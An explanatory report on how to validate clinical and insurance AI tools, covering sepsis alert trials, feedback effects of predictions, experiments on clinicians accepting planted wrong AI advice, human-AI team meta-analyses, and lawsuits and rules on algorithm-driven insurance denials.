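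Every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert, so it measures the difference between fast and slow responses, not the difference between having TREWS and not having it. Scientific American nevertheless reported that the results suggest TREWS reduced mortality.

It also doesn't show that responding quickly saved lives, because clinicians may respond faster to patients who are easier to save. In the invented example below, 600 patients have an obvious infection and a 5% risk of death, and 400 have several illnesses and a 20% risk. How quickly clinicians respond doesn't affect anyone's risk.

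| | Prompt response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an obvious infection | 480 | 120 |
| Patients with several illnesses | 120 | 280 |
| Deaths | 48 | 62 |
| Mortality | 8% | 15.5% |

Mortality is almost twice as high after a late response to an alert, but only because clinicians took longer with complicated patients. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age and blood pressure. It's harder to adjust for a doctor's impression of the patient, or for the better overall care on a well-staffed ward that also answers alerts quickly.

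In May 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis warning system from Suchi Saria's laboratory. Saria, who led the development of TREWS, told epocrates that screening patients before clinicians suspect sepsis creates lead time, and that "lead time is what changes outcomes in sepsis". Her claim is plausible, but to test it researchers need to compare these patients with similar patients whose clinicians receive no alert.

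### What randomised trials add

Few researchers make that comparison. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies looked at clinical outcomes in practice. Some studies compare outcomes before and after a hospital introduces alerts. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes one in which sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after a hospital began sending alerts to nurses. The alerts may have caused the drop, but as in the second Utrecht study, something else may have changed in the meantime.

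In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to have their clinicians see the alerts or not. This roughly balances the two groups on patient complexity, staffing and other factors, including those that nobody recorded.

The 2026 review reports two such trials. One randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis at a single centre to care with or without an alert, which showed clinicians a warning in the record and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without it, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first four weeks was 24.1 with the alert and 22.5 without it. This is good evidence that the warning and the pharmacist notification together helped, but the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the pharmacist.

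The other trial, in a Thai hospital, compared 256 patients with sepsis whose clinicians received alerts with 318 whose clinicians didn't. With alerts, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without them. The median wait was only four minutes shorter with alerts, at 46 minutes instead of 50, although the model's discrimination was excellent, at 0.93. Even a very accurate model has little room to help when clinicians already treat most patients within an hour.

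Both analyses covered only patients with sepsis, so they leave out people who received unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm. An alert can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would make the average patient with sepsis look healthier even if nobody benefited.

The SCREEN trial was designed to avoid this problem by comparing deaths among all ward patients. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, 45 wards in five hospitals began with masked alerts, which the software recorded but did not show to staff. Every two months, five more wards, chosen in random order, switched to visible alerts. During the changeover, the researchers could therefore compare wards with and without visible alerts over the same period, which helps separate the effect of the alerts from other changes over time. The main outcome was death in hospital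 within 90 days.

SCREEN based its alert on a short bedside score, so it tests the value of alerting staff more than that of machine learning. According to Critical Care Reviews, even a small effect on mortality can matter across many patients, but hospitals must weigh it against harms such as complications from antibiotics.

Trials can also test whom to alert. *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, a registered trial listed by Veeva, tested a simple rule-based alert by assigning 25,668 participants to four groups: no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescriber, or both. The rule is equally accurate in all four, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from who, if anyone, received the alert.

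### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A sepsis alert can look like a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis. For example, a hypothetical model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, of whom 40 will develop sepsis without early treatment. Another 18 cases will occur among the 900 patients it doesn't flag. If clinicians ignore the alerts, the model flags 40 of the 58 cases, or 69%, and 40% of its alerts are correct.

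If clinicians treat all 100 flagged patients early and prevent 30 of the 40 cases, only 10 of the flagged patients develop sepsis. The model then seems to catch 10 of 28 cases, or 36%, and only 10% of its alerts seem right. Both figures would be much higher if clinicians ignored the alerts. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch off the model even though acting on its alerts had prevented 30 cases of sepsis.

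van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest that this effect sheds new light on results such as the poor ones from Michigan in 2021. It probably doesn't explain those results, because, according to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study had removed hospitalizations in which the model could have sent alerts.

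The opposite can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

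In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 50 survive with radiotherapy but only 30 without it. When the hospital treats everyone, the model's discrimination is about 0.60. If it stops treating the fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months, but discrimination rises to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

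A calibration check would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicted 50% survival for the second group and only 30% survived. But a developer might then retrain the model on the new outcomes. The retrained model would correctly predict 30% survival without treatment, and the hospital would have what looked like a better reason to withhold radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was well calibrated before a hospital used it to choose treatments and is still well calibrated afterwards, either the treatments did not change or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Perfect calibration throughout is therefore a bad sign for a model meant to improve outcomes. The proof covers only hospitals that used to treat everyone or no one and whose mix of patients stays the same, so a real hospital shouldn't apply it mechanically.

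### What monitoring can do

A hospital knows which patients died, but not which of them would have lived with a different treatment. It should therefore monitor the sepsis alert model's accuracy along with deaths, time to antibiotics, and antibiotics given to patients who turn out not to need them. If the model's accuracy falls while fewer patients develop sepsis, the hospital should find out why before it switches the model off or retrains it.

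Records of what clinicians did after each alert help but are not enough, because patients whose alerts clinicians ignored differ from the others, as in the TREWS comparison. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This weakens the feedback but is also not enough, because it leaves the developer with fewer and less typical patients.

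An advisory model has an advantage here because some doctors will treat a patient despite a hopeless forecast, and those patients provide some evidence that the forecast was wrong, much as loan officers' overrides do. A system that withheld the treatment automatically would produce no such evidence. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with a form of life support that takes over the work of the lungs. If a rigid rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients because their predicted survival is below 10%, nobody will notice when the technology improves enough to save them.

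The best remedy is a randomised comparison group, which van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend. It is easiest to set up before staff depend on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but the hospitals were already relying on them for care. A hospital about to replace the original version could still introduce the new one ward by ward in random order, as SCREEN did, and compare patients' outcomes under the two versions.

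## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

An advisory model needs less testing than a decision-making one only if the people it advises will catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether doctors do by deliberately giving them wrong advice. This is a more direct test than trials of sepsis alerts, which can't settle the question because they measure how patients fare overall, not what clinicians do when an alert is wrong.

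### Planted errors in medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

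| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. But the radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy when the suggestion was wrong combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which would be a very poor record for a real product.

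*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment is weak evidence that wrong AI advice doesn't sway very experienced readers.

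A larger randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians did worse with incorrect advice in nine of ten studies.

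The total damage depends on how often the model is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting an AI error in only 12 readings. This is reassuring about this system, but it is much weaker evidence of how the pathologists would cope with a worse one.

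### Wrong advice from language models

Training in AI doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

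Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because it averages over six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If those three were unaffected, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the other physicians were also unaffected, the difference among those who consulted it was roughly 40 points. As with the mammograms, the comparison is with good advice rather than no advice.

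Doctors may also make the same mistake as an AI without having seen its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 voice consultations between thirteen family doctors and simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in a randomly chosen set. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestions visible and 38.8% with them hidden, so most of the agreement with wrong suggestions might have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the system. Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases when they could see the suggestions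 and 62.3% when they could not.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers judged a language model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Clinicians let 67 of these recommendations (58%) into the final record. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, so a harmful recommendation in the record does not always harm the patient.

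### What physicians catch when they answer first

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own. The published counts are detailed enough to show where the catches of wrong advice came from, and the table reconstructed from them covers all 736 decisions.

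| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%.

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors, in every case by keeping a right answer they already had. In the 44 cases where physician and CORA both started out wrong, no physician reached the right answer, even though they had just examined the sources. If this is typical, a reviewer who couldn't have decided the case alone will add very little protection against wrong advice.

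The citations helped physicians in some cases and harmed them in others. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Some of this difference may arise because physicians who had already accepted CORA's answer might be more likely to think its sources supported it. But developers shouldn't assume that citations make an advisory model safe.

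### Good advice that people ignore

In the CORA study, physicians also rejected 61 of the 171 right answers that would have corrected their own mistakes. They lost more correct answers this way than they kept by resisting wrong advice.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 physicians were randomly assigned to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' scores, yet GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources alone. That comparison was exploratory, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points, but it suggests that the physicians with GPT-4 had access to good advice and made little use of it.

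Physicians have done somewhat better in later trials. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested workflows in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not do better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

The updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, in a randomised study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases based on real requests for a specialist's opinion: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The plans were better with AI, but here too they scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

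When physicians did use the assistant, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the assistant's. The physicians therefore knew useful things that GPT-5.4 had missed.

### Why radiologists misuse accurate predictions

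In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Accuracy meant agreement with five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

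Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, a mistake they call automation neglect. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, making them 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and is also 31%, so it gives the radiologist no new information. If she treats it as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, they become 16 to 9, or 64%, and she may treat a patient who probably doesn't have pneumonia.

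In their theoretical analysis, automation neglect alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, but double counting can make them worse off. This also helps reconcile their results with those of Dratsch and colleagues, since a radiologist can give accurate predictions too little weight on average and still be misled by a particular wrong one.

### 106 experiments with people and AI

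*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. A negative figure means the combination did worse.

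| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – when the task was to choose among set options | −0.27 |
| – when the task was to create something | 0.19 |
| – when people alone did better than AI alone | 0.46 |
| – when AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |

The average loss of 0.23 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, could be zero, but it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Including an explanation or displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

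The last two rows matter most for validation. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best where the model is weakest and adds least once the model is more accurate than its reviewers.

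The results varied widely between experiments, most of which predate current language models. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which also found that teams outperformed both of their members less often than expected. The exception for creative tasks may not last, because the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study wrote free-text plans, which is closer to creating than to choosing, and many AI systems still outscored them.

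Neither meta-analysis shows that hospitals should remove the doctors, because average accuracy counts a trivial error and a fatal one equally. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still stop the worst mistakes, and studies have to measure whether that happens.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers who catch a model's errors when it is new may get worse at it over time. A 2025 study in Poland looked for this decline among experienced doctors who had begun using AI during colonoscopies to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of cases before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

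The study was observational, and The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the researchers acknowledge other changes may have influenced the result. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% earlier without it. Either the AI failed to make up for a loss of skill or something else, such as the mix of patients, had changed.

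Yuichi Mori, the senior author, pointed out that earlier trials would have exaggerated AI's benefit if doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill through using it. Validators who don't record clinicians' unaided performance before they start using a model may not be able to recover that baseline later.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial of 5,013 colonoscopies, did not find that doctors lost skill after using AI. Seven inexperienced doctors detected polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% while they had it, and 36.3% when they worked without it again. The first and last rates were not significantly different. Six experienced doctors showed no significant change. With only 13 doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For now, skill loss is a risk to monitor,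 but it hasn't been established.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it when it is wrong.

Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that could not justify letting an unreliable algorithm decide can adopt it anyway by adding an official who signs off. This reassures the public, and the agency can blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. A public review would then decide whether they may go ahead.

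The gain of 0.64 for people working with AI over people working without it measures the value of adding a model to a person. Oversight policies assume that adding a person to a model makes it safer, and the evidence is mostly against that assumption when the model is the stronger of the two. Green's first argument is therefore well supported for ordinary review, but it is less clear that better-designed review must fail.

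### Which remedies work

Warnings about individual recommendations have the best experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

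Three language models from different families produced the ratings, so the physicians received new information as well as a better display. Other models may easily spot an error a researcher inserted but miss one they would make themselves, so a hospital should test such warnings on errors the model made on its own before relying on them. The results from Jabbour and from Vaccaro and colleagues show that explanations have a much poorer record.

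Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the advice have not been shown to be more accurate than those who see the advice immediately. Physicians in the CORA study recorded their answers first and still abandoned 17 right answers for wrong ones, and the study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first. The healthcare meta-analysis found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Recording a first judgment is still useful for measurement, because without it nobody could have known that all 31 catches came from physicians who already knew the answer.

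Hiding the AI's answer from some reviewers is also a way to measure its influence, as in the simulated consultations. There is less evidence that it works as a safeguard. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite one strategy that reduced automation bias by withholding some recommendations, and Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest withholding the ones the AI is uncertain about.

Most of these experiments plant known errors in the advice, but they don't show that planting errors routinely keeps reviewers alert. Telling reviewers about their mistakes may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A hospital that planted errors in live work would also need a reliable way to remove each one before it reached a patient.

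Selective referral sends some cases to a person and leaves others to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated from their experimental data that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. They did not test this division in a clinic. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain in those three, 0.22, could be due to chance. MASAI, which used AI to choose how many radiologists would read each mammogram, is the strongest evidence that a mild version of selective referral works in practice.

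### Measuring what a reviewer adds

The basic measure is how often reviewers override wrong advice compared with how often they override right advice. Someone who rejects 10% of recommendations at random will catch 10% of the errors without adding any protection. In the CORA study, physicians ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it was right. They could somewhat tell good advice from bad, but because CORA was usually right, they introduced more errors (67) than they prevented (31).

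The validator then has to weight the errors by the harm they would do. Those physicians would still make CORA safer if the errors they prevented were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the ones they introduced (67 / 31). The validator can't tell from an override rate whether this is true, so the test needs cases whose correct answer and likely harm are known.

Waiting for natural errors is slow when a model is rarely wrong. At the pathology system's error rate of 2.3%, a hospital would need about 2,200 readings to collect 50 wrong ones. Planting errors in a separate test is faster, but the test still needs enough of them. If reviewers catch 32 of 40 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. Reviewers should have their normal workload and time limits during the test, since a catch rate measured without time pressure doesn't show how many errors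 people catch when they sign off insurance claims in seconds.

The test should include missing advice as well as wrong advice. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors, and a reviewer who checks only what is on the screen can overlook them.

Hospitals need to repeat the test because reviewers' behavior changes over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI system to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. To find out whether the radiologists had stopped checking, the hospitals would need independent readings of a random sample of the accepted flags as well as the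 rejected ones.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend tracking how often clinicians follow wrong advice and how long they take to verify it, with limits set in advance that trigger action. One sensible limit is the point where reviewers cause more harm than they prevent. If a hospital can't show that its reviewers are within that limit, it should validate the model as if the model made the decisions alone.

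## Insurance denials and welfare debts with little human review

Reviewers in experiments on wrong advice at least have time to read each case. In American health insurance, a doctor may sign a denial prepared by software, and the signature does not show whether the doctor read anything about the patient. The Australian government stopped having officials check many welfare debts before it demanded repayment.

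### Cigna's list of procedures and diagnoses

After a test, a clinic sends the patient's insurer a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. The insurer Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those that justify the procedure. It can approve a matching claim automatically. If the codes don't match, it sends a proposed denial to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

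In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

The savings depended on reviews being this quick. An ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, probably less than an ordinary review costs.

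Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each by hand would add expense without improving care. His argument is reasonable for small claims, but a doctor who only confirms that a code is missing from the list can tell whether the rule ran correctly, not whether it suits the patient.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nicholas van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

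Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of a California lawsuit filed, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. By this description, the doctors mostly reviewed information that the list already uses.

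Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In the California case, Cigna argued that PxDx kept this promise because doctors approved the denials. The federal district court rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

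The court also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of a California law under which only a qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that reviews took 1.2 seconds. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and found no real dispute that PxDx had never reviewed a claim from three of the six plaintiffs.

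Two plaintiffs remained in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed to spend the following months arguing over whether the case can proceed as a class action. Trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. Cigna called it a "copycat suit", Healthcare Dive reported.

### A forecast of when nursing care should end

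nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. UnitedHealth uses the model in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run plans for older Americans with government funding.

A forecast like this could help staff plan a discharge while they watch how the patient recovers. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth let the forecast determine when coverage ended. They say the model is wrong 90% of the time and that UnitedHealth knew this, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that they also allege the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the forecasts.

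The news outlet STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day forecast, that is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average stay, a case manager could still give one patient five extra days, but would have to shorten other patients' stays by a total of about five days. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide.

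No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The plaintiffs rely on plan documents that said clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The case therefore depends on who made the decisions as well as on how accurate the model was.

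In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents, including records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies the main allegations and any liability, and points out that the court has not certified a class. Shortly before that filing, the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

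### What the Senate investigation found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. The report draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

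UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care in nursing and rehabilitation facilities in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. During those years the company was introducing several tools to automate its reviews.

In an early test of one tool at UnitedHealthcare, staff handled cases faster and refused more of them. The company said the tool helped staff find evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The investigators noted that clinicians still made the refusals. The tool was formally advisory, but it changed what reviewers decided. UnitedHealthcare would have needed independent doctors to review the additional refusals to find out whether the reviewers had become more accurate or merely stricter.

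The investigators did not show that nH Predict caused the rise. A company presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator using it to choose the best place for a patient's care, but this does not prove that the tool ended anyone's coverage. An insurer can evidently become much stricter without a model. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022 after training sessions for reviewers, though the investigators could not establish how much Humana used predictive tools for refusals.

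An insurer's finances can affect its choice of model. According to its records, CVS tested a version designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought should be refused. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, an insurer that counts only its own costs will set a different threshold from one that weighs benefit and harm to the patient.

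The subcommittee's staff recommended stronger rules to keep predictive tools from having undue influence on human reviewers. They warned that nurses and doctors might feel pressure to rubber-stamp a tool's recommendations even if the insurer used it only to approve requests.

### Rules that ask for more than a signature

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare applied this rule to software that predicts how long a patient will need care. An insurer may use the prediction, but it cannot end coverage on that basis alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

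The rule is a test of the reasons for a denial, so a signature alone does not satisfy it. But it sets no minimum for how closely the reviewer must read the file. Software could fill a letter with details from the patient's record, and a doctor could approve it without checking any of them. An auditor who saw only the letter might not notice.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, gives more detail on what the review must involve. It covers AI, algorithms "or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that a list of codes is not an algorithm. The software may not deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Regulators may inspect the tool. If reviewers had only 1.2 seconds, they could not have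 met this standard, but an inspector would still need records of what they opened and for how long to establish that.

Later state laws vary in how much human review they require. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions even in part, and lets its insurance commissioner audit their use. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying care as not medically necessary. That rule is easier to satisfy, because a reviewer who adds very little may be enough. State insurance laws generally do not govern Medicare Advantage coverage or health plans that employers fund themselves, so they would not have protected the patients in the nH Predict case.

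### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, used to require prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to check requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine for pain. Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a financial reason to deny requests.

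Medicare says a qualified clinician must review every denial in its prior authorization pilot, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for records about the program. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics doubt this is enough, because of automation bias and heavy workloads. The requirement ensures that a clinician takes part, but whether the clinician really reviews the case depends on working conditions that Medicare would have to measure.

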